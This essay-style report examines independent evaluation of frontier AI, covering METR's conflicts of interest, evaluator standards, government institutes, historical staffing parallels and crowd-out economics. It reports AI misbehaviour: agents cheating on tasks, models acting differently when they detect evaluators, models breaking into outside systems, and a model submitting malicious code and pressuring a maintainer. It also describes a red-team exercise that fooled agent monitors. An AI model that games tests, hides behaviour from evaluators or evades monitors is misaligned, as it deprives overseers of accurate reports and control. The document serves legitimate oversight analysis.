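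To support the complaint about effective altruism, Gyges traces a chain of connections that begins with Coefficient Giving, whose main backers have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. When it was called Open Philanthropy, Coefficient Giving also funded the research centre from which METR split off. METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a programme at the RAND Corporation that Coefficient Giving had financed. Gyges suspects that the money was always likely to end up at METR, but admits to having no proof.

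Others distrust the movement for a different reason. Bak-Coleman dismisses the idea that AI is about to destroy humanity as "crank claims" and doubts evaluators whose funders take it seriously. Some critics therefore expect METR to go easy on Anthropic because it has friends there, while others expect it to exaggerate the danger because of its donors. METR could lose the confidence of both groups even if it never published a false finding.

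Gyges's last objection is that Anthropic can take back any authority METR has. METR's staff know that the company can end the arrangement if they are too difficult. Gyges ranks this objection below the others, but it is arguably the most serious because it does not depend on anyone's friendships or motives.

METR and its defenders have several replies. METR refuses money from developers and their staff, and its policy is to disclose any conflict it cannot remove. A spokesperson told Curi that Christiano joined the OpenAI board after the investigation had finished. In an earlier statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR denied having audited GPT-4 or Claude and said it had not meant to claim that it provided meaningful oversight. Anthropic, not METR, made the comparison with bank supervisors.

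Developers and safety officials add that AI research has always been a small, close-knit field, and that people who have worked on the most advanced models are well placed to evaluate them. They are right, and some of the alternatives proposed in September support their point. Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese developers review each other's models, and a former Trump adviser wanted John Carmack, a celebrated programmer, to step in. But a shortage of unconnected experts only explains why the conflicts of interest exist, and gives a sceptical reader no reason to discount them.

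METR's record is a better defence. In 2026 it said publicly that one Anthropic risk report did not support its own conclusion and that a later one understated how far AI was speeding up the company's research. An evaluator that wanted only to please its friends would not have published either finding. But outsiders cannot see whether METR softened the wording or what it decided not to pursue.

METR's conflict policy has a sensible test, which Bak-Coleman quotes to criticize METR. Staff should imagine publishing every detail of a conflict and ask whether a reasonable outsider would then trust the assessment materially less. Many outsiders probably would if they knew every detail of the social ties. They could still reasonably believe METR's published findings while wanting a second body with different social ties and donors to look at the same evidence. Gyges also proposes that METR hire an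 accounting firm to publicly review its conflicts of interest, which METR could do at once.

### The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions

Two days after Gyges's essay, on 18 September, a group of evaluators published an open letter on what it would take to make embedded evaluation credible. More than a hundred people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Arvind Narayanan. Several signatories work at organisations that would do the evaluating. They set five conditions:

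1. Developers should rely on evaluators that are meaningfully independent, keep full editorial control, and disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest. At a minimum, AI developers should not own or govern the evaluator or have other significant business with it, and the evaluator should accept no payment or reward that depends on its findings.
2. Developers should bring in different viewpoints and kinds of expertise. They should embed several organisations, each with deep technical knowledge, across the most important risks. They should also encourage evaluators to say where they disagree with one another or with the company's staff.
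3. Evaluators should be open about their methods, their findings, their access and the terms they work under. Developers should help by limiting non-disclosure agreements, letting evaluators speak promptly and freely to the board and other oversight bodies, and allowing them to publish findings and evidence. Any redaction process should have a time limit and should protect only critical interests in intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security and public safety.
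4. Developers should not be able to retaliate against evaluators for using reasonable methods, discovering information or reaching unflattering conclusions. Evaluators need reasonable protection from retaliatory lawsuits, and funding that they can count on even after a harsh report.
5. Evaluators should have the same access as the developer's own highly privileged employees, except to sensitive data that belongs to customers or other third parties. This covers the systems, data, tools and physical spaces that senior staff use for comparable risk assessments, as well as candid one-to-one conversations with relevant staff.

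Most of these conditions concern independence and fair procedure, and the second covers competence. Legal authority is largely missing. The signatories want conditions like these codified and enforced, but for now they are asking developers to grant them. OpenAI's November agreements, which limit access and publication, fall well short of these conditions.

The AI Evaluator Forum points to its AEF-1 standard as an example of how to write down such terms. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, reviewed the 19-page standard and found large gaps. Evaluators have to state whether anyone on the team works for the developer or a direct competitor at the time of the evaluation, so someone who left the developer last month, or has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. Scientific journals usually look further back. *PNAS*, for instance, counts competing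 interests from the previous 48 months.

While METR was assessing Anthropic, one of its evaluators was discussing a job with the company. The answer to the standard's question about simultaneous employment was still "No". METR disclosed the talks alongside its report, although that question did not require it to.

AEF-1 also deals only partly with competitors. An evaluator must disclose any stake a rival developer holds in it, but the standard does not expressly forbid the rival from controlling it. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire now works inside OpenAI. Nothing public suggests that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. American heart specialists have a stricter rule for the panels that write their treatment guidelines. A member with ties to the maker of a competing drug can join the discussion but cannot vote on affected recommendations.

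These gaps would be easy to close. The Forum could adopt the journals' 48-month period, add a question about job offers and keep people with financial ties to a competitor out of the final judgement. Future access is a harder problem, because an evaluator may go easy on a developer in the hope of being invited back, and no conflict-of-interest form can remove that hope. The letter's fourth condition addresses retaliation, but it lists protections only against lawsuits and loss of funding, and a developer can quietly punish an evaluator by not inviting it back. A multi-year contract would help, and a legal right of access would help more.

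### Whether evaluations mainly serve developers

Some critics argue that outside evaluations do harm. An evaluation prevents an accident only if somebody has to act on a bad result. Where no law requires that, the developer can release the model anyway and mention that respected experts examined it. Outsiders also end up having to show that a model is dangerous, when the developer should have to show that it is safe. Talented people and donors who might have campaigned for binding rules spend their time and money on testing instead. Gyges makes a version of this argument, writing that the plan to embed METR looks like an attempt to evade oversight.

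Press coverage of METR's arrangement gives the critics some support. In October, Boero (2026) told French readers in the headline of *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the company would not be able to silence its evaluators. Three weeks later, METR published its heavily redacted assessment. The headline was fair, since Anthropic had no veto over the conclusions, but a reader who saw only the headline would have credited Anthropic with more openness than it delivered.

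Binding rules need somebody to carry them out. A legislature can require developers to accept outside testing much more easily if evaluators already exist, have workable methods and know what access they need. England's national poor law similarly drew on what the towns had already tried. Illinois has now ordered yearly audits, and its auditors will need someone to learn the work from. Evaluators also give legislators an account of the risks that doesn't come from the developers.

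This answer depends on a law following. Voluntary evaluation could also reassure legislators enough that they do nothing, and it is too early to tell which effect is stronger. Still, people can support both voluntary evaluation and a law. Henry Papadatos, who runs the nonprofit SaferAI, signed the Forum's letter and also told Curi that what developers are doing is good but rests only on their goodwill, which he does not think is enough. The letter describes embedded evaluation as a complement to other oversight, not a replacement for it.

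So the objection applies more strongly to what developers say about evaluations than to the evaluations themselves. Evaluators could partly address it with contracts that forbid a developer to present the evaluator's involvement as approval of a model. They could also open each report with the important questions they could not answer. METR already does something close to this when it lists the evidence it could not discuss.

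### Government evaluators and elections

A government body with a legal right of access would not depend on developers to invite it back, but it would be vulnerable to election results, as the American institute has found.

The Biden administration created the US AI Safety Institute within NIST in November 2023. In June 2025, under President Trump, the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. In 2026 it became CAISSI, its third name in about three years. The organisation was founded to study safety, and now also has the job of opposing foreign rules it considers burdensome.

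This makes the center's findings easy to dismiss. A Republican could have attributed an alarming report in 2024 to the Biden administration's preference for regulation, and a Democrat can attribute a reassuring one today to Trump's dislike of it, even if the same scientists ran the same tests. The center has also stopped publishing its research, so neither can check the findings.

Government employment does not put much distance between evaluators and developers either. The institute's first head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, had worked at OpenAI and now sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation.

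The White House offers little alternative to private evaluators. Curi reports that some of its officials share the view that these evaluators are too closely tied to the top companies, but the administration prefers the industry to police itself. One official said "These people are not 12-year-olds" and that the companies have the most expertise.

In Britain, a change of government did not have this effect. A Conservative government founded the AI Safety Institute in 2023, and the institute went on testing models after Labour won the election of July 2024. Labour renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. The institute has no more legal power over developers than its American counterpart, so it probably survived more because the parties agreed on it than because of its legal position.

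English poor relief survived a much sharper change of regime. Mary I, a Catholic, came to the throne in 1553 and reversed most of her father's and brother's religious policy, but her Parliament renewed the poor law in 1555. Catholics and Protestants both wanted the parishes to feed the poor. Testing whether models help with biological weapons and cyberattacks may be similarly protected, because politicians in both American parties fear those dangers, and the renamed center still does it. Testing whether a model deceives its developer or resists its control has less support in Washington, so a government evaluator has a reason to leave it to others to improve its own chances of surviving the next election.

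## Staff and expertise in the new body

A government can create an AI evaluator quickly, but many of the people who know how to run the tests work for the developers. Two hospital systems had a similar problem when public authorities took over from religious orders. Paris replaced its nursing sisters with lay nurses it had trained, while Quebec mostly kept the existing ward staff.

### Paris trains its own nurses

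The republicans who ran Paris in the late nineteenth century wanted Catholic sisters out of the city's public hospitals. Le Mans Université's *The secularization of Paris' hospitals at the end of the 19th century* dates the sisters' departure from eleven institutions to between 1882 and 1888, and from the last two, Hôtel-Dieu and Saint-Louis, to 1908.

The physician Désiré-Magloire Bourneville, who led the campaign, knew the hospitals would need trained replacements. With the city council's backing, he opened municipal nursing courses at the Salpêtrière hospital in 1878 and later at several others. *L'histoire de l'Ecole d'infirmières de la Salpêtrière* (Leroux Hugon, Poirier and Ricou, 1997) explains why the courses failed. The hospitals hired almost anyone who applied, including women who could not read, so the teachers had to start with primary-school lessons. One supervisor complained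 that the schools enrolled laundresses and ward boys who had no use for the classes, then gave everybody a diploma to improve the statistics.

In 1907 the city's hospital service, the Assistance Publique, opened a proper nursing school at the Salpêtrière and kept the municipal courses running.

| | Municipal courses, from 1878 | Salpêtrière school, from 1907 |
|---|---|---|
| Students | Any hospital employee below the rank of doctor | Women with at least a primary-school certificate who passed an entrance examination |
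| Time | Two or three hours a week, in the evening after work | Two years, living at the school |
| Teaching | 61 lessons planned in 1880, plus practical exercises | 272 lessons in 1909–10, plus placements across the hospital |
| Pay and housing | Very low wages and crowded dormitories | An allowance of 10 francs, later 20, and a room each |
| Commitment | None; the diploma brought a promise of promotion | Five years' service, including the training |

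The first class graduated in 1909, a year after the sisters had left the last hospitals and 31 years after Bourneville's first lesson. For most of that time, Paris relied on nurses who few people thought were well trained. In 1901 a hospital doctor told his colleagues that neither the recruitment nor the teaching met the standard Parisians had a right to expect. Léonie Chaptal, a pioneer of social work, took the municipal course and called it a systematic sham.

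Some of these critics had their own interests. Chaptal opened a private nursing school in 1905, and another critic, Anna Hamilton, wanted nurses to come from the same social class as doctors. But Bourneville, who had every reason to defend the teaching, also complained that it remained mediocre. None of this shows whether patients did better or worse than they had under the sisters.

The evidence for the later school is better. Within six months of the outbreak of war in 1914, the army was asking for its graduates. *Soigner à l'Assistance publique de Paris 1914-1919* (Chevandier, 2014) reports that 5,600 people were caring for patients in the city's public hospitals by the end of the war. Only 0.6 per cent of them, or about 34, were religious sisters, compared with just over 40 per cent nationally.

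Paris eventually got a lay workforce, but it had trouble keeping its best nurses. By 1917, about 150 of the school's roughly 500 graduates had left the Assistance Publique, to its director's regret. An AI evaluator that trains newcomers well should expect similar losses, because developers can hire its trainees as soon as they are useful.

### Sisters who stayed

Brejon de Lavergnée (2021), in *Les religieuses qui soignent*, finds that sisters in French hospitals outside Paris generally stayed until the 1960s and 1970s, when their orders ran short of recruits. They kept their places by accepting the state's demand for professional training.

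In 1902 the French prime minister, Émile Combes, told hospitals to open nursing schools. His circular stressed that devotion was not enough without technical instruction, and the nursing sisters took it as a threat to dismiss them. Members of the Daughters of Charity, the largest nursing order, earned 1,148 nursing diplomas over the next two decades. Nearly a quarter of these sisters began training in 1903–04, when the danger of dismissal seemed greatest.

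The effort soon slackened because the diploma was not compulsory, the fear of expulsion faded, and hospitals disliked losing sisters from the wards while they studied. France gained fourteen nursing schools before 1905 but only nine more by 1928. So the old provider's staff could meet a new standard, but they worked hardest at it while they believed somebody might replace them.

### Quebec's hospitals come under the state

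In 1961, religious orders owned 104 Quebec hospitals, which made up 35 per cent of the province's hospitals and held 58 per cent of the beds (Charles, Guérard and Rousseau, *L’Église, les assureurs et l’accès aux soins hospitaliers au Québec (1939-1960)*, 2003). Sisters also managed 23 lay-owned hospitals.

By then most of the newer employees were lay people. The number of beds had doubled since 1939, and the orders could not find enough sisters to staff them. The sisters kept the management posts, which blocked promotion for lay staff, some of whom had better training than their predecessors.

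Lay staff also cost more than the sisters, who had worked for little or no pay. The new employees joined unions and won higher wages and shorter hours. During the 1950s, pay grew to more than half of the hospitals' running costs. Unpaid labour had helped the church provide care cheaply, and governments could not count on keeping that labour when they took over.

Quebec began paying for hospital care in January 1961, and an act of 1962 put the hospitals under the province's authority. *L'hôpital du Saint-Sacrement à l'heure de la Révolution tranquille (1960-1970)* (Tremblay Lamarche, 2021) follows one of them, in Quebec City. The Sisters of Charity transferred it to a new corporation in 1965. In 1968 the hospital got its first lay director, Paul Pleau, who had already been an administrator there for several years. The number of sisters on the staff fell from 71 in 1961 to 38 in 1969.

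Training was the last function to change hands. The sisters kept running the hospital's nursing school, which taught nearly 2,000 women in all, until it closed in 1972 and public colleges took over. This order was much safer than the one in Paris because the supply of nurses never depended on an untested school.

Even so, in 1968 the hospital lost many of its doctors, including several in key posts, to a new university hospital. The medical director expected to feel their absence for some years because replacements were hard to find. An AI evaluator could also lose its specialists to another public body, and if a government sets up several evaluators at once, they may mostly recruit from each other.

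Quebec's new public services also hired people directly from the Church. The province had 32,418 sisters in 1961 and 27,905 in 1971. Palard (2020), in *Les religieuses québécoises en reconversion dans la mouvance de la Révolution tranquille*, notes that many who left religious life found work easily and immediately because the state was expanding.

The sisters who had been in charge were less welcome. Larochelle (2022), in *La Révolution tranquille fut-elle une entreprise de masculinisation de la société québécoise ?*, interviewed three historians about what happened to them. One, Marie-Claude Thifault, said that the laymen who replaced the sisters as directors accused them of having no diplomas, which was false in several cases. The psychiatrists who took over mental hospitals had never managed one. Some of the reforms of the 1960s came from plans that sisters had drawn up in the 1940s and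 1950s but could not fund.

Another of the three, Aline Charles, said that historians still know surprisingly little about how the handover worked. It is hard to say how much the hospitals lost by pushing out experienced managers. But the hospitals clearly took a needless risk by judging people's competence by their connection to the old provider. People who now distrust anyone who has worked at an AI company could make the same mistake.

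### Where evaluators find their people

AI evaluators can likewise train newcomers, as Paris did, or hire people from developers, as Quebec's public services hired former sisters. A government can also leave the testing to developers' own staff and make them meet an outside standard, as the French provinces did. The yearly audits in Illinois come close to this last approach.

METR seems to do a good deal of training. Its *Progress Report* (2026), covering March to June, lists researchers hired from top doctoral programmes, infrastructure contractors who became full-time employees, an experienced chief operating officer and the founder of a nonprofit. METR competes with developers for some of the same people. Developers can offer them shares that may become very valuable, and neither a nonprofit nor a government institute can match that.

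The teams working inside developers are small. METR has six people at Anthropic, and Apollo Research has six at OpenAI. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, thinks an audit team needs to match the development team role for role. He says in Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that nobody can audit a role the audit team lacks.

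By that standard, six people cannot audit a company with separate specialists in training data, computing hardware, security, monitoring and much else. But the standard is probably too strict for an evaluator with a narrow question. For example, one METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors its AI agents for severe misbehaviour. The researcher played a misbehaving model and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the notes and brainstorming behind the attack, so METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to do the same.

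### Moving between developers and evaluators

Staff move in both directions between the AI industry and the organizations that evaluate its models. Paul Christiano went from OpenAI to the US institute. Christina Knight, an early recruit to the same institute, left for Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to developers. She discusses the move in *Christina Knight on AI Safety Institutes and Testing Frontier AI Models* (Frazier, Knight and Patja, 2025). An Anthropic employee recently joined METR, and one of METR's evaluators was discussing a job with Anthropic while assessing the company.

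Former developer staff know which shortcuts a team under pressure is likely to take, and which records would reveal them. They may also still have friends at the company and own its shares. Selling the shares would remove the financial conflict, but the friendships are harder to deal with. Embedding evaluators in a company can also create new friendships. Chiodo worries about evaluators who enjoy Friday drinks with the people they are assessing, and the law professor Lilian Edwards told Krywko that the arrangement was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

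Other fields use cooling-off periods, which restrict certain work for a time after someone changes sides. American federal ethics rules normally bar a new official from matters involving an employer they left within the past year, if a reasonable person would doubt their impartiality. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 bars an accounting firm from auditing a company whose chief executive or senior finance officer worked on its audit for the firm in the previous year. The AI Evaluator Forum's standard has no cooling-off period.

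A one-year rule would be a bigger problem for AI evaluators than it is for accountants. Suppose an engineer leaves Larkfield, the invented developer, to join an evaluator. After a year away from Larkfield's models, much of what the engineer knew about them will be out of date. The engineer could assess other developers in the meantime, but there are only a few, and some will be Larkfield's direct competitors.

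The case for a waiting period is stronger when staff move from the new body to a developer. An evaluator who hopes to work at Larkfield next month has a reason to be lenient with it today, and a year's delay would weaken that reason without wasting any fresh knowledge. The delay would also make evaluation less attractive to people who may later want to work for a developer, so the new body might have to pay them during the wait.

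### Keeping up with new models

New models arrive every few weeks, and tests become less useful over time. Knight describes how test answers can leak into developers' training data. A model may then answer every question correctly but do badly on slightly different ones. Once every model scores close to 100 per cent, the test no longer shows which is better.

Harder tests take more work to build. METR found that AI agents can already complete some software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, provided that progress is easy to check. Suppose an evaluator wants 20 new tasks that each take an expert three weeks, and has two experts try each one to confirm the difficulty. Those attempts would take 120 weeks of skilled work, or more than two years for one person, before any model took the test.

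Staff then have to check the results. METR found that agents had cheated on some of the long tasks they appeared to have completed. An evaluator that recorded only the scores would have credited the agents with abilities they had not shown.

Models may also behave differently for evaluators. In August 2026, Transluce reported an experiment that gave models the same tasks but varied who the user appeared to be. The differences were small on average, but models tended to reason at greater length and answer more cautiously when the user appeared to be from an AI company. Older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they had recognised the person. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that newer models no longer do this visibly, and that the field does not really know how to solve the problem.

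Chiodo would sample a model's work when the model does not detect that it is being observed. Steinhardt objects that sampling ordinary use does not reveal new problems before they happen. Each is right about part of the job, so an evaluator needs people who can study real use and people who can design tests for dangers that have not yet appeared.

METR's approach is to assess a whole company periodically instead of rushing to test each model at release. This suits a small staff and also covers models that the company uses only internally, though a dangerous model could appear between assessments. METR has also released Hawk, its software for running evaluations on a large scale, and at least one government unit uses it. With shared tools, new evaluators don't have to hire engineers to build their own.

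### Using AI to evaluate AI

AI can do some of the work that evaluators lack the staff for. Knight describes testers who bypass one model's safeguards and then use it to attack the safeguards of another. Models can also read far more records than people can, so METR and Redwood Research used them to review the agents' activity in the Hugging Face incident.

That investigation relied mostly on OpenAI's own model, whose summaries were sometimes misleading. A developer's model might miss the same problems as the system it is checking, or rate its maker's other models too favorably. Using a second company's model would help, but models from different companies can still make the same mistakes.

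Human spot checks are likely to miss rare misconduct. Suppose Larkfield's agents produce 100,000 records, of which 50 show serious misconduct, and an AI reviewer finds 40 of them. A person who then reads 500 of the remaining records at random has only about a 5 per cent chance of finding any of the ten that the reviewer missed.

A better check is to plant 20 invented examples of misconduct among the records. If the AI reviewer finds 16 of them, it is probably catching about four fifths of the real cases, provided the invented ones are equally hard to spot. Writing realistic examples takes someone who knows how agents misbehave, so the evaluator still needs experts, even though AI saves it a great deal of reading.

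### When the evaluator causes the problem

Moving tests to an outside body also moves some of the security risk there. METR (2026) explains how thieves got the key to its AI credits that March. A researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud computer, through an app largely written by AI. A flaw in the app switched off its login protection, leaving the machine open to the internet for several days. The researcher had no access to sensitive data, which limited the damage. METR did not notice the theft sooner because its evaluations routinely use huge numbers of tokens and produce strange errors, and the key had no spending limit.

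The attack in May came closer to sensitive material. The attackers, who seemed to want money and possibly access to advanced models, used AI agents to search METR's public systems for weaknesses. One of those systems had a flaw that could have exposed unpublished evaluation data, including data from sensitive models, which METR had stored there by mistake. METR took the system offline with nearly everything else, then restored it a few days later without noticing the flaw. An independent security researcher found and reported the flaw, and METR paid a reward. METR found no sign that the attackers had discovered the flaw.

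METR has since separated its public systems from its internal ones, tightened its rules on where staff may keep its data and keys, and added spending alerts where it can. It has hired a head of security and plans to hire a full-time security engineer. These changes are sensible, and they show that even a small evaluator needs security specialists as well as people who evaluate models.

Tests can also harm outsiders. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models reached the internet through an outside company's test environment and broke into the systems of three organisations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* attributes the internet access to a misconfiguration in that environment.

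The UK AI Security Institute's accident in July 2026 was different because the institute had deliberately given the model internet access. It was testing Claude Mythos 5 with its cyber safeguards off, which lets evaluators see what a model can do without those safeguards. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted.

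The institute is still responsible for the test's design, whatever the model did. It was running the test because it did not know how the model would behave, and the maintainer of the software project had never agreed to take part. An evaluator that switches off a model's safeguards needs engineers who can isolate the test from other people's systems, and someone with the authority to stop it.

In August, Anthropic said it was analysing the incidents in depth and planned to work with METR on an independent review. METR is a slightly awkward choice to review the British incident because the UK institute is one of its donors, but very few other bodies have the staff to do it.

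## What happens to capacity in the old institution

Hiring more people at METR or at a government institute increases total AI testing only if developers don't cut their own testing by the same amount or more. Economists call it crowd-out when one provider's expansion causes another to do less. If an outside body starts running 100 tests a year and the developer drops 30 of its own, the total rises by 70, but if the developer drops 100, the total stays the same.

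Simple economic models of giving predict complete crowd-out, where private gifts fall by a dollar for every dollar the government gives. Suppose a woman gives $50 a year to a soup kitchen because she wants it to have enough food. The government then taxes her $20 and passes the money to the kitchen. If she cuts her gift to $30, she and the kitchen each have as much money as before. Donors mostly don't behave like this, partly because many enjoy giving for its own sake, which economists call a "warm glow". Most studies have found little or no crowd-out, but many of them could not separate the effect of public spending from the effect of whatever had caused the spending, such as a recession.

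### Church charity under the New Deal

Many American clergy welcomed the New Deal, and their churches gave less to charity once it began. In *Faith-Based Charity and Crowd Out during the Great Depression*, Gruber and Hungerman (2005) investigated whether federal relief caused the decline. They used the yearbooks of six large Protestant denominations, which together had more than a fifth of the country's churches: the Southern Baptists, the Northern Baptists, two Presbyterian churches, the Congregational Christian Churches and the Lutheran Church–Missouri Synod. They measured charity as congregations' spending on everything except their own running costs and upkeep, and compared it with public relief spending in the same state for each year from 1929 to 1939.

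Adjusted for prices, charity averaged $3.27 per member between 1929 and 1932 and $2.30 between 1933 and 1939, a fall of 30 per cent. It stayed fairly flat during the worst years of the slump and dropped sharply in 1933, when the New Deal started.

The timing suggests that government relief crowded out church charity, but the Depression could distort the comparison in either direction. A state with a deeper slump got more federal relief, and its churchgoers had less to give, so charity could fall where relief rose even if neither affected the other. A deeper slump also brought more hungry people to the churches, and if churches spent more in response, charity and relief would rise together and hide any crowd-out.

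Gruber and Hungerman therefore needed an instrument, meaning a source of differences in relief that was unrelated to how badly a state was suffering. Their main one was the length of service of a state's congressmen on the House Appropriations Committee, which controlled the relief budget. Harry Hopkins, who ran the largest relief programmes, had wide discretion over where the money went and seems to have favoured the states of the congressmen who voted on it. Each extra month of service brought a state about 1.2 cents more relief per resident.

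In Texas, for example, Congressman James Buchanan chaired the committee until he died of a heart attack in 1937. The next year, relief spending in Texas fell by 15 per cent, compared with an average of 2.5 per cent in other states. His death had no obvious connection with how much Texan Baptists gave to their churches, so if their charity then rose, the loss of relief is a likely explanation. The study pools many such changes and uses only the effect that committee service had after 1933, because before then there was no New Deal money for a committee member to bring in.

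With this instrument, each extra dollar of relief reduced church charity by about 2.9 cents. A simple comparison without it gives only 1.15 cents, so differences in need probably masked some of the crowd-out.

Their second instrument was state law. Many relief programmes required states to contribute money, but 30 of the 48 could not easily borrow it because they first had to hold a referendum or amend their constitutions. These states received $2.58 less relief per resident, although they had closely resembled the others in income, employment and farming before the New Deal. This instrument gives a larger estimate, 6.2 cents.

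The larger figure is hard to believe. It implies that without the New Deal, churches would have increased their charity by about a third during a depression. It also drops almost to zero when the study leaves out one Presbyterian denomination. The estimate of 2.9 cents is more stable and accounts almost exactly for the actual fall in church charity.

This estimate leaves out, most importantly, the Catholic Church, which published no comparable figures. The estimate's measure of charity also includes foreign missions and payments to church headquarters, which relief in Ohio or Texas was unlikely to affect, so the effect on local charity may have been larger than estimated.

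The flat spending before 1933 is also hard to reconcile with Greene's account of churches that lost half their income and cut charity first. Falling prices explain some of the difference. They dropped by about a fifth between 1929 and 1932, so a church could hand out a fifth less cash and its spending, adjusted for prices, would still look flat. Need also grew so quickly that level spending would have felt like a collapse to people seeking help. But the two accounts still disagree about how far church charity had fallen before the federal government stepped in.

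### A large share of a small total

Between 1929 and 1932, American churches spent about $180 million a year on charity. New Deal relief averaged about $2 billion a year from 1933 to 1939. Each dollar of relief reduced church charity by 2.9 cents, which comes to about $58 million a year, or roughly 30 per cent of what the churches had been spending.

The loss was about 30 per cent of church charity but only 3 per cent of public relief, so church charity was about a tenth the size of public relief. It could therefore shrink by nearly a third while the total help available to the poor rose greatly. There was about $34 of public relief for each dollar lost from church charity. The net gain was smaller than this suggests, because states and cities had already paid for some relief before 1933, and the study counts public spending only from that year.

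The same figures are a reason for caution about cutting government spending. If churches replaced only 3 cents of each dollar cut, they would have to spend that money about 34 times as effectively as the government did for the poor to be no worse off.

### When the state withdrew

In 1996, a federal welfare law barred many non-citizens from food stamps, disability benefits and other programmes. Hungerman (2005), in *Are church and state substitutes?*, used records from more than 11,000 congregations of the Presbyterian Church (USA) between 1994 and 2000 to see how they responded. Their charity grew most in counties with many non-citizens, as we would expect if churches were making up for the lost benefits.

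In the one denomination studied, the average congregation spent about 40 cents more per member on its community for each dollar that welfare spending fell per resident. About half of Americans belong to a church, so if other denominations reacted the same way, churches replaced about 20 cents of each lost dollar. Leaving out Medicaid, the health programme for poor people, raises this to 38 cents. These figures are rough, and the margin of error on the 20 cents runs from about 6 to 34 cents.

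Some capacity does come back, but at least three fifths of the lost benefits went unreplaced. It is unclear whether the churches could have kept up the extra spending. Their members did not give noticeably more, so the money may have come from bequests, rents or other parts of the budget. These churches had also never stopped doing charity. In a survey from about that time, 60 per cent of American congregations had a food pantry. Expanding a pantry is much easier than reopening one after the volunteers have left, so the study is weak evidence on whether an abandoned service would return.

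Hungerman also studied an expansion of public help. A 1990 Supreme Court ruling forced the government to make it easier for disabled children to qualify for Supplemental Security Income, a benefit for poor people who are old, blind or disabled. The number of children receiving it more than tripled between 1989 and 1995. *Diversity and Crowd-out* (Hungerman 2007) used data on about 20,000 United Methodist churches a year to compare church charity before and after the change in counties with more and fewer poor children. Each extra dollar of benefits reduced church charity by about 15 cents on average, with a reduction of about 20 cents in racially homogeneous counties and only 5 cents in the most diverse ones.

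| Event | Change in public spending | Churches studied | Estimated response per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Deal, from 1933 | Relief rose to about $2 billion a year | Six Protestant denominations | 3 cents less charity |
| Disability benefits for children, from 1991 | Benefits rose by about $7 billion a year | United Methodist Church | 15 cents less charity on average |
| Welfare reform, from 1997 | Many non-citizens lost benefits | Presbyterian Church (USA) | 20 to 38 cents more charity |

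Hungerman explains the difference between counties by people's reasons for giving. People who mainly want poor children to have enough will give less once the government provides for those children, while people who give for the satisfaction of it don't have that reason to cut back. If people in diverse counties care less about the overall level of help, most of the giving that remains will be for the satisfaction, and public spending will barely affect it.

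The responses in the 1990s look much bigger than the one in the 1930s partly because churches' charitable spending was larger relative to the new government spending. In the 1930s, churches with $180 million to spend could have offset at most about 9 cents of each New Deal dollar, even if they had closed every charity they ran. In the early 1990s, American congregations spent about $24 billion a year on charitable work, over three times the increase in disability benefits, so they could in principle have offset the whole increase.

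AI evaluation is more like the 1990s in this respect. The outside evaluators are probably still much smaller than the developers' own teams, so developers have plenty of room to cut their own evaluation capacity.

### Substitutes or complements

Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer, employs 40 people to test its models, and six outside evaluators arrive. Larkfield's managers may treat them as substitutes for their own staff and move some of their biologists to other work, because respected experts now do the biological tests. If Larkfield reacts as strongly as the Presbyterian churches did at the top of the estimated range, the six outsiders will displace about 2.3 of its staff, and the total number of people testing its models will rise from 40 to nearly 44.

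This could still be a net loss if the people who leave know much more about the model than the people who arrive. Six outsiders would make up for the loss of 2.3 insiders unless each insider did more than about two and a half times as much useful work as an outsider. An insider who helped train the model might well do that much.

A company may also react differently from a congregation. A meal from the government replaces one meal from the church, but a favourable report from an outside evaluator might reassure Larkfield's board enough to close a whole internal team. If ten internal evaluators left when six outside ones arrived, the total number of evaluators would fall.

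The opposite prediction is that outside audits increase the need for internal work. Auditors need test results, monitoring records and people who can explain them, so an audit gives Larkfield a reason to hire more staff.

METR's work with Anthropic supports this prediction. *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assessed the company's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by secretly working against people. METR relied on a lot of material from Anthropic's staff, including the risk report itself, sample data from earlier alignment tests, and a critical review by an internal team that looks for flaws in such arguments. Anthropic also had to fill in a checklist of METR's assumptions and answer follow-up questions, such as how it knew that its monitoring worked.

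The review then created more work. A draft listed six significant problems and 17 minor ones. The published version listed three significant and nine minor, partly because Anthropic had dealt with some of METR's objections. METR also recommended more tests and better tracking of incidents, which Anthropic's staff would have to carry out.

One review of one company cannot show that its safety team grew as a result. The extra work might also take people away from testing. If Larkfield assigns four of its 40 testers to answer auditors' questions full-time and doesn't replace them, it will be well documented but will do less testing.

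The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, gives reasons for both predictions in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). It says that outside assessments "complement – but do not replace" internal safety work, but also that outside specialists let a developer get expert help without "maintaining large standing teams" for every kind of risk. The Forum's members have an interest in the first statement because it supports their keeping control of most testing. The second is an admission that outside help can save them staff.

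Both statements can be true because outside assessors do different kinds of work. An assessor who repeats a developer's tests or checks its reasoning needs the developer to have done that work first. A specialist who designs biological tests for a developer with no biologists gives it less reason to hire any. An assessor who tests a model with entirely separate methods could strengthen or weaken the developer's own capacity, because managers may hire more staff after an alarming result or decide after a favourable one that their own tests are unnecessary.

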